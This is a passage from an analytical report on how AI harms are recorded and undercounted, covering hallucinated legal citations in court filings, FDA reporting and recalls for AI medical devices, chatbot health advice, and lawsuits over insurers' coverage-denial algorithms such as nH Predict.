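The models' error rates suggest that either most filers remove invented citations before filing or most invented citations in filings never reach a written decision, though these data can't show which matters more. Suppose a draft contains ten citations and each has a 6.57% chance of being invented, as with GPT-5.1. If the errors are independent, about half of such drafts contain at least one fake (1 − 0.9343¹⁰ = 49%). The 524 decisions from 2025 would then correspond to only about 1,100 unchecked drafts in the United States. At GPT-4o's rate of 1.23%, 12% of drafts would contain a fake, and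 the 524 decisions would correspond to about 4,500 unchecked drafts. Real errors probably cluster in certain drafts, which would raise both estimates, but they still look very low for a country with so many lawyers and self-represented litigants.

Courts miss some invented citations. A Georgia trial judge sided with a party who had apparently relied on fake AI-generated citations, and an appeals panel later threw the order out. Belanger (2025), in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, reports that this seems to have been the first known ruling of its kind.

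The errors may also be getting harder to spot. A database search will expose a case that doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the argument. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir found in Charlotin's database, a filer had misdescribed a real authority. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If better models invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, recorded incidents could fall faster than harmful errors.

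### Legal work that leaves no public record

All of these decisions come from litigation, which is only part of what lawyers do. Scientific American points out that court errors are comparatively easy to track because proceedings are public and lawyers face penalties for false claims. Neither condition holds for contracts. If an AI-drafted contract contains a clause that no court would enforce, the other side's lawyer may notice during negotiations, and the two lawyers will fix it in private. If nobody notices, the clause does no visible damage unless the parties dispute that exact point, perhaps years later. Even then, they will argue about what the clause means, and neither side will have much reason to ask whether a model wrote it.

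Errors in private advice are even harder to trace. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant it is too late to sue, the tenant doesn't sue, and there is no filing for an opponent to check. Lawyers must keep their advice to clients confidential, and a firm that discovers its own mistake will usually prefer to settle quietly.

Bad advice is more likely to become visible when someone acts on it in court. The March 2026 Bloomberg Government article *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* described a lawsuit in which an insurer accused OpenAI of practising law without authorisation. The insurer alleged that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability dispute she had settled. The insurer would have had no reason to sue if she had only regretted the settlement in private.

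The large count of legal incidents is therefore a count of litigation incidents. An evaluator who used it to choose which legal software to test would pick tools for writing briefs and ignore tools for drafting contracts, without evidence that the contract tools are safer.

### Rules, penalties and whether they work

Lawyers already had a duty to check what they file. The American Bar Association (ABA) applied this duty to AI in a formal opinion in July 2024, and courts have since added their own rules. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output, according to Demir. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch for its citations and quotations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that another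 state's amended court rules require filers to verify that cited authorities exist. The Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a certification rule for AI.

Penalties vary a lot. In Vaquill's count of American cases involving lawyers, the median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though some of the figures include legal fees. Courts often penalise people less if they admit what they did. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their filing.

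There is little evidence that any of this has reduced the number of cases. American decisions rose from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025, the first full year after the ABA's opinion. AI use was also growing, so the rise doesn't prove that the opinion failed. The fall reported for 2026, if it is real, coincided with better models, heavier publicity and new rules. A fair test would compare similar courts that adopted a rule at different times. It would also need the number of AI-assisted filings in each court, which courts don't collect.

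It isn't clear that courts have become stricter. Langham writes that "judicial patience for unverified citations has evaporated". But according to the same article, courts imposed financial penalties in 97 of the 524 American cases from 2025 (19%) and in 58 of the 668 from the first seven months of 2026 (9%). Referrals to disciplinary authorities fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to penalties. The mix of lawyers and self-represented people barely changed between the two years, so it can't explain the drop in penalties.

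Experiments suggest that warnings have limited effects on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Scientific American describes a Boston University study in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT was unreliable at summarising academic sources and at complex mathematics. The students checked the summaries more often, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they checked the mathematics. In a Wharton School experiment, cash rewards for correct answers and feedback on each item reduced people's reliance on faulty AI but did not eliminate it. Penalties might work similarly, although a small risk of a fine months later is a much weaker incentive than immediate feedback.

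Rules for lawyers also do little about self-represented people, who account for about 60% of the American cases. They have no licence to lose, and many can't afford the commercial databases needed to check a citation. American courts had fined at least 24 of them by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. Liu and colleagues, who found that court guides for these litigants don't mention hallucinations, recommend giving everyone free access to court opinions. Canada already has a free database covering all its jurisdictions, so its judges can reasonably expect anyone to check whether a case exists.

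Courts could instead screen filings with software as they arrive. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and legal excerpts with planted errors, it caught 84% of the errors and was reliable at finding cases that didn't exist. But its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Court staff would still need to check the warnings, unless the tool screened only for cases that don't exist.

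Better records would at least make it possible to tell which measures work. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report every AI-related penalty to the federal courts' administrative office. This would make the count of penalties more complete, but it would still miss fake citations that nobody catches.

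## Recalls and injury reports for medical AI

Medicine already has compulsory reporting of the kind that Oliver Roberts proposed for American courts, but it covers only part of the AI that doctors and patients use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale and collects reports of injuries afterwards, but it does neither for products that don't legally count as devices. Software that marks possible tumours on a scan normally counts as a device, but software that writes up a doctor's notes normally doesn't, and neither does a general chatbot, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

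| | Authorised devices | Clinical software outside device law | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Scan analysis, heart monitors, surgical navigation | Note-taking, some decision support | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini |
| FDA review before sale | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory injury reports to the FDA | Yes | No | No |
| Where harms may appear | FDA reports, recalls, lawsuits, press | Voluntary reports, press | Press, lawsuits |

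Algorithms that insurers use to deny coverage can also harm patients, but they are insurance systems and follow different rules.

### How a device reaches the market

The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* put the FDA's public list of AI devices at 1,614 in September 2026. None of them used generative AI or a large language model. IntuitionLabs notes that the list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it from AI-related terms in public summaries.

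The FDA authorises these devices by three routes. Premarket approval is the strictest and applies to the riskiest products. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device, which the maker must independently show to be safe and effective. For 510(k) clearance, the maker only has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices then listed (96%) had come through 510(k).

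A company can get 510(k) clearance for a device without a trial on patients, by comparing the device with an older product. That product may have had no AI in it, according to a Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). It may also have had little clinical testing, so a lack of clinical evidence can carry over from one product to the next.

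Many makers do some clinical testing anyway. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 (56%), reported no study for 218 (24%), and lacked this information for the other 180. Such a study may show that software reads scans accurately without showing that patients do better. The title of a 2026 paper gives the number of devices tested for that benefit: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

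The FDA has also lost some of the people who check these products. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main testing unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that the workload of some reviewers nearly doubled. A government spokesperson said the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products.

### Why injury reports don't give a harm rate

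Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer, its importer and the hospitals that use it must report certain events to the FDA, according to the FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*. These events are deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could lead to either, according to Chen's *FDA MAUDE Database* (2026). Doctors and patients may also file reports. The FDA publishes the reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

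A recall is a separate step, in which a company corrects or removes a product that is defective or could hurt someone. The company can act on its own, or after the FDA notifies it of a problem, requests a recall or orders one. The correction can be as simple as a software update, so a recalled device may still be on the market.

The FDA warns that reports in its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* (MAUDE) database can't on their own show how common an event is, because people under-report events and the reports don't show how often people used the device. MAUDE also doesn't show what share of events goes unreported.

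The number of reports isn't a reliable count of events. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, while makers of eligible devices can group certain malfunctions into a summary, and 552 of the 903 AI devices were eligible. A report also doesn't establish that the device caused the event. Reuters found 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one event and that some of the others came from problems with how data were displayed. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the reports alone don't show whether it is correct.

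The engineering company StarFish Medical describes a further difficulty with AI. If a diagnostic program is supposed to be right 90% of the time, one wrong answer doesn't look like a malfunction. A hospital would have to compare many results with the correct diagnoses to discover that accuracy had fallen to 80%. MAUDE collects reports case by case, so it is poorly suited to finding that kind of fault.

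Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of medical devices that use AI. Only about 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The total isn't a count of AI failures, because these devices can also fail for unrelated reasons, such as a bad battery in a heart monitor. But 115 is probably an undercount of software problems, because someone who sees a wrong reading may not know that software produced it.

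Serious faults can also go unreported. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE for the same 903 devices. By their figures, 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report. Matching by name may have missed some reports, but an absence of MAUDE reports is weak evidence that a device works.

The FDA is replacing MAUDE with a combined system for all the products it regulates. It launched the system in March 2026 and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May, but MAUDE was still receiving monthly updates in August, according to The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026). The new system should make reports appear faster and easier to search. But companies' reporting duties are unchanged, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026),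 so the system still won't include the number of times devices are used.

### What two studies of recalls found

Recalls are better evidence of a fault than single reports, because a company has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). It counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate recall, so one fault that affected several products counts several times.

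Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with AI.

Lee and colleagues' best-known finding is that 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, which they describe as about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. That 43% is a share of the recalls. As a share of all the AI devices, they estimate that 3.4% were recalled within one year and 8.2% within five.

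The comparison with other devices is shaky because many AI devices were new when the study ended. A device cleared in 2024 couldn't yet have had a recall after its first year, while the comparison study covered devices cleared between 2008 and 2017, which had probably had more time for late recalls. Still, AI recalls do seem to come early. The 3.4% and 8.2% estimates adjust for how long devices had been on sale, and they imply that about four in ten of the devices recalled within five years were first recalled in year one.

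The study also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that public companies sell more units, which gives faults more chances to be noticed. The analysis adjusted for year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for sales.

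Ren and colleagues modelled the time from authorisation to recall in a June 2026 follow-up. Of the 43 recalled devices, half were recalled within 458 days (about 15 months) of authorisation. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one.

That difference shrank a great deal when the model adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Devices with missing study information had 1.39 times the recall hazard of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues counted this as evidence of increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true figure was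 above 1.

The adjustment may go too far, however, because the model also controlled for problems reported after launch. If a lack of testing causes recalls by letting those problems through, controlling for them hides part of the effect. The method is also designed to shrink weak associations towards zero. Missing clinical evidence is therefore probably associated with more recalls, but the size of the association is unclear. The two studies used nearly the same list of devices, so they don't independently confirm each other.

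Hardware was much more clearly associated with recalls. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, and most of the gap remained after adjustment. Some of those recalls must have been for ordinary mechanical or electrical faults, so using the recall rate of "AI devices" as the failure rate of medical AI would partly measure the reliability of hardware such as cables and sensors.

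### The TruDi navigation system

The Reuters investigation examined in detail the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021, about three years after it went on sale. Until then the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of those cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

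Reports rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, a roughly ninefold increase in the yearly rate. However, FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using reports to evaluate a change in event rates. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, an unchanged harm rate would produce the same rise. Lawsuits and publicity could also have made people more likely to report.

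It isn't clear how the AI would have caused the alleged errors. Acclarent described software that identifies parts of a patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. Tracking the tip of an instrument sounds like a different function. The two functions may be connected, but an investigator would need the software and its logs to find out.

TruDi has had at least one location fault. An FDA recall entry describes a mismatch between the actual position of the tip of a curette (a scraping instrument) and its position on the screen. The entry lists a software version and a clearance number dating from 2019, two years before Acclarent announced the AI, and doesn't identify AI as the cause. The recall is therefore evidence that the display could be wrong, but not that machine learning caused the error.

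The two stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, are suing in Texas. The same surgeon, who had worked as a paid consultant for Acclarent, operated on Ralph in June 2022 and Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent rushed the AI to market and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the supporting records private.

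Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but didn't design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when an adverse event took place. It said there was "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI to any injury. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026. Integra is right that the reports can't prove TruDi caused an injury, but they can't rule it out either.

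How much this case adds to an incident count would depend heavily on the source. It led to at least 100 reports to the FDA and two lawsuits, but Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 has only one entry about a sinus operation.

### Decision support outside device law

In 2016 Congress took some clinical software out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, a product must meet four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out:

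1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostics, or patterns and signals from other measuring systems.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends what to do.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

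The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid regulation. The new guidance allows a single recommendation in some products. It also allows some risk scores, such as an estimate of a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke based on test results and lifestyle. Software that calls for an immediate response still counts as a device, because the FDA worries that time pressure encourages automation bias.

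Cooley objects that the FDA's only citation for this worry is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That is a fair criticism of the FDA's sourcing, but researchers have since tested clinicians' trust in AI directly.

Lawyers differ on how much the guidance changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift, because it keeps many existing policies. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) emphasises that companies can now sell more products without FDA review. Both can be right, because a modest change in wording could still release a commercially important group of products from FDA review. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment. A day later,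 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

When a risk score stops being regulated as a medical device, its maker no longer has a device maker's duty to report injuries, so recorded incidents could fall even if the software harms as many patients as before. A researcher comparing FDA reports from 2025 and 2027 would need to know which products had stopped being regulated as devices.

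Without mandatory reporting, an error in clinical software may become public only if a journalist hears of it. In one case, a sepsis alert nearly harmed a dialysis patient. A nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, objected that the fluids used to treat sepsis could dangerously overload the patient, and a physician ordered a different treatment. Scientific American reported the case in February 2026, "a few years" after it happened, according to Incident 1374 in the AI Incident Database.

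Note-taking software, often called an ambient scribe, is probably even harder to track. It listens to a consultation and drafts the record. If it writes down the wrong dose, a later doctor may see the mistake without knowing that the software made it. The AI Incident Database lists a 2024 settlement between Texas and one supplier, Pieces Technologies, over the accuracy claims in its marketing, but the settlement doesn't establish that any patient was harmed.

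ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. Scribes were the AI tools they encountered most often. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% hadn't, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and counts respondents, so it can't give an error rate. But the large share who weren't sure suggests that many errors go undetected and so don't pass the first of the six filters.

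ECRI has since opened a confidential channel for reporting AI errors, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. This should help hospitals learn from each other, but it may improve public incident counts much less, because ECRI shares its findings with the person who reported the problem and publishes hazard reports, not a full list of cases.

### Chatbots as medical advisers

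ECRI ranked the misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026, ahead of sudden losses of access to electronic records. ECRI warned in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* that chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. When ECRI asked one chatbot whether staff could place the return electrode for electrosurgery over a patient's shoulder blade, it wrongly said they could. Following that advice would put the patient at risk of burns.

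ECRI bases its ranking on expert judgement, informed by incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests, not on a count of injuries. It tested only general chatbots, not products built for health such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

A product built for health isn't necessarily safe. *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (OECD, 2026) summarises an independent study in which ChatGPT Health failed to recommend emergency care in more than half of serious cases. An Oxford-led study found that chatbots were no better than traditional sources of health guidance. The OECD's monitor classified that study as an AI incident because bad advice can harm users (*AI Chatbots Found to Give Inaccurate and Risky Health Advice*, 2026). Strictly, research showing that advice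 could hurt someone describes a hazard rather than an incident. If the monitor counts such studies as incidents, its healthcare total will partly reflect how much researchers publish.

General chatbots aren't regulated as medical devices, largely because their makers don't sell them for diagnosis or treatment. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software for patients can still be a device if it meets the legal definition. Many people use general chatbots for medical questions regardless of what the makers intend. ECRI cites an OpenAI analysis that found more than 40 million people a day used ChatGPT for health information.

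At that scale, even a very low harm rate would produce many injuries. If, hypothetically, one in a million of those daily users were harmed by following bad advice, that would be about 40 people a day, or 14,600 a year. Few of these cases would appear in any database, because a person who stays at home with a serious illness after reassuring advice may never mention the chatbot to a doctor. Harms that chatbots prevent would be just as hard to detect, so the calculation can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

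### The 295 incidents in public repositories

In *Uncovering AI's hidden risks*, Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues (2026) surveyed all these kinds of medical AI using 488 health-related records from 15 sources, dated 2012 to 2025. About 40% of the records were duplicates, and removing them left 295 incidents. With help from a language model, they classified 120 incidents as diagnostic and clinical errors, 92 as bias or unequal treatment, and 77 as problems of privacy, data security or surveillance.

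The paper defines health broadly. One of its cases is a chatbot that encouraged an adolescent to kill his parents, which is of little use to a hospital testing diagnostic software. The paper attributes 243 incidents to the United States and 57 to Britain, but its country figures add up to 347, so some incidents are presumably counted more than once.

Denecke and colleagues compare the 295 incidents in the repositories with about 4.4 million reports in MAUDE and infer that people significantly under-report AI incidents. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because MAUDE covers all medical devices, most of which have no AI. The 1,401 reports that Reuters matched to AI devices are a fairer comparison. That is still nearly five times the number in the repositories, over a much shorter period, even though the repositories also cover chatbots, bias and privacy. The 1,401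 FDA reports include duplicates and events that AI didn't cause, so the true ratio could be lower.

Better incident reports could narrow this uncertainty. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) proposes that each report give the product and version, the output, what the clinician did next and how badly the patient was hurt. It also recommends including an exposure denominator where one can be defined. For TruDi, that could be the number of operations with each version of the software, which would allow a proper comparison of its safety before and after AI was added.

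## Algorithms that deny health coverage

American health insurers already report some of the denominators that are missing for medical devices. Companies that sell Medicare Advantage plans (private alternatives to Medicare, the federal health programme for older people) must tell the government how many requests for care they decide, how many they deny and how many denials they reverse on appeal. These reports don't record whether an algorithm was involved. Most public information about algorithms in coverage decisions comes from lawsuits and the journalism they draw on.

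### How nH Predict works, according to each side

The best-documented case is Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, which patients and their families filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. It concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed to manage care after a hospital stay. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates how long the patient will need care and gives a target discharge date.

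The complaint alleges that naviHealth's management of its staff turns this estimate into a cut-off date. Managers allegedly told employees to keep stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation, within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and disciplined or fired those who deviated. On a single 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so the target presumably applied to averages over many patients. The company allegedly stopped paying around the predicted date, regardless of what the patient's doctor advised.

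Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing care from 1 July and stopped on 20 July, about two and a half weeks into his physical therapy. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. The company admits the dates of coverage but denies that it ignored his medical records. The complaint's account of his care doesn't include nH Predict's estimate for him, so readers can't compare the estimate with the date payments stopped.

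UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid that helps families and staff prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care. The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care, but only about 122 physicians can deny it. It says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It adds that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation (approval before care begins) in May 2023, and that naviHealth doesn't use it for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals.

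The two accounts differ less than they seem to. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a stay should continue. At each review, a coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a physician, who may end coverage. An estimate of 17 days could therefore lead to a review on day 16 that would otherwise have happened on day 25. The tool would then have influenced when coverage ended, even if a physician made every denial. The size of that influence would depend on whether coordinators felt pressure to refer cases and whether physicians judged those cases independently.

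Some of the plaintiffs' denials fit their theory poorly. Darlene Buckner and William Hull say UnitedHealth refused to authorise their care in late 2023 and July 2023 respectively. UnitedHealth says coordinators had by then stopped using nH Predict for such requests. Frank Perry's case includes denials of inpatient rehabilitation, for which the company says it did not use the tool. If the company is right, nH Predict had nothing to do with those decisions.

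### What the court has allowed

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two allege breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. They depend on whether UnitedHealth followed its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that any patient needed more care, and a win wouldn't show how often nH Predict was wrong.

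In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers' goals were and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It doesn't have to produce the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, so the plaintiffs may learn what managers wanted from the tool, but they won't be able to rerun it on old cases and count its errors.

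The same order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, the rise could have come from naviHealth's staff and policies, from nH Predict, or from both.

Nearly three years after the suit began, no court had decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The two sides had been disputing UnitedHealth's late attempt to raise a filed-rate defence, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*,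 2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), dated 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies the main allegations and notes that the court hasn't certified a class. If the court never does, the case will cover only eight patients rather than everyone whose coverage naviHealth ended.

### Humana, Cigna and State Farm

Humana also used naviHealth and faces a class action on nearly identical facts, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). If nH Predict underestimates how long some kinds of patient need care, the same mistake could affect customers of both insurers. This would be a correlated failure, a fault that appears at several companies because they share a supplier.

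The suit against Cigna concerns a different system, PxDx. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. The main issue is whether the doctors read the claims at all, since denying claims without reading them could break a promise of individual review even if the system were perfectly accurate.

In December 2022, Black homeowners sued State Farm in an Illinois federal court, alleging that its fraud-screening algorithms subjected their home insurance claims to more delays and paperwork than those of white homeowners. In 2023 the judge allowed one claim of discriminatory effect to continue under the Fair Housing Act. The alleged harm is mainly extra scrutiny, which would not appear in a count of denied claims. The plaintiffs relied on a survey of homeowners because individual customers can't see how the company treats others.

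### What reversed appeals can show

The Lokken complaint refers to nH Predict's "90% error rate" because the plaintiffs allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but haven't yet proved it. The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from 2021 data on plans sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

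Medicare Advantage patients appeal much more often. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

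The best figures on skilled nursing come from a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which examined how 19 insurers handled requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials they appealed.

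Out of 1,000 such denials, patients would appeal 180, and insurers would reverse 171 and uphold nine. Nobody would review the other 820. Suppose that every reversal corrects a mistake and every upheld denial is correct. The error rate could then be anywhere from 17.1% (171 in 1,000), if all 820 unappealed denials were correct, to 99.1% (991 in 1,000), if all 820 were wrong.

The same reasoning works for any set of denials. Let *a* be the share that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed and *q* the unknown error rate among denials that nobody appeals:

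**error rate among all denials = a × r + (1 − a) × q**

Since *q* is between 0 and 1, the error rate is at least a × r and at most 1 − a × (1 − r). The table gives these bounds for several sets of figures. The appeal and reversal rates for the two kinds of hospital come from Healthcare Dive, which reported that patients appealed about a third of those denials.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed, of those appealed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
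|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation admissions, June 2024 | about 33% | 43% | 14% | 81% |
| Long-term hospital admissions, June 2024 | about 33% | 36% | 12% | 79% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| The Lokken complaint's figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

The reversal rate for skilled nursing is more than twice the rate for long-term hospitals, but its minimum error rate is only five percentage points higher. Because almost nobody appeals, the complaint's figures are the weakest evidence, even though they sound the most damning.

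The range narrows a little if we assume that patients who appeal have cases at least as strong as those who don't. Then *q* can't exceed *r*, so the error rate can't be higher than the reversal rate. For skilled nursing, the error rate would be between 17% and 95%. The assumption is plausible because doctors are more likely to help with a strong case, but it could fail if the sickest patients are the least able to appeal.

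The minimum may also be too high. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked the required documents. If that explained half of the 171 reversals, the minimum would fall to 8.6%. Insurers might also concede cases that aren't worth fighting. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed skilled nursing denials. Either the original decisions were extremely poor, or the company concedes to nearly anyone who appeals.

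Reviewing a sample of all denials, appealed or not, is a much better way to measure errors. The inspector general did this in an earlier study, and its experts judged 13% of prior authorisation denials to be wrong, according to APTA (2022), the American physical therapists' association. If that 13% is combined with KFF's appeal figures for 2024, the error rate among unappealed denials would be only about 4%. The calculation mixes years and treats every reversal as an error, so the 4% is only an illustration. But it shows that insurers could reverse 81% of appeals while getting 87% of denials right. APTA notes that mistaken denials were especially common for a few services, including stays in facilities after hospital, so the error rate for nursing care could well be higher than 13%.

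Errors per request are more useful than errors per denial for choosing which systems to test. Insurers denied 12% of skilled nursing requests, so the bounds imply that between 2% and 12% of all such requests ended in a mistaken denial. The unit also matters when comparing companies. KFF found that UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and its rival Elevance 4.2%, but both issued about 13 denials per 100 enrollees because Elevance handled 3.0 requests per enrollee and UnitedHealth only 1.0.

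None of these figures measures nH Predict. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth skilled nursing denials that were appealed, but these were admission decisions from June 2024, a year after coordinators had reportedly stopped using the tool for such decisions. Becker's reports that naviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation. The company says it doesn't use nH Predict for either. If that is true, its denial rates were high even without the algorithm, which weakens the case against nH Predict but still reflects poorly on naviHealth.

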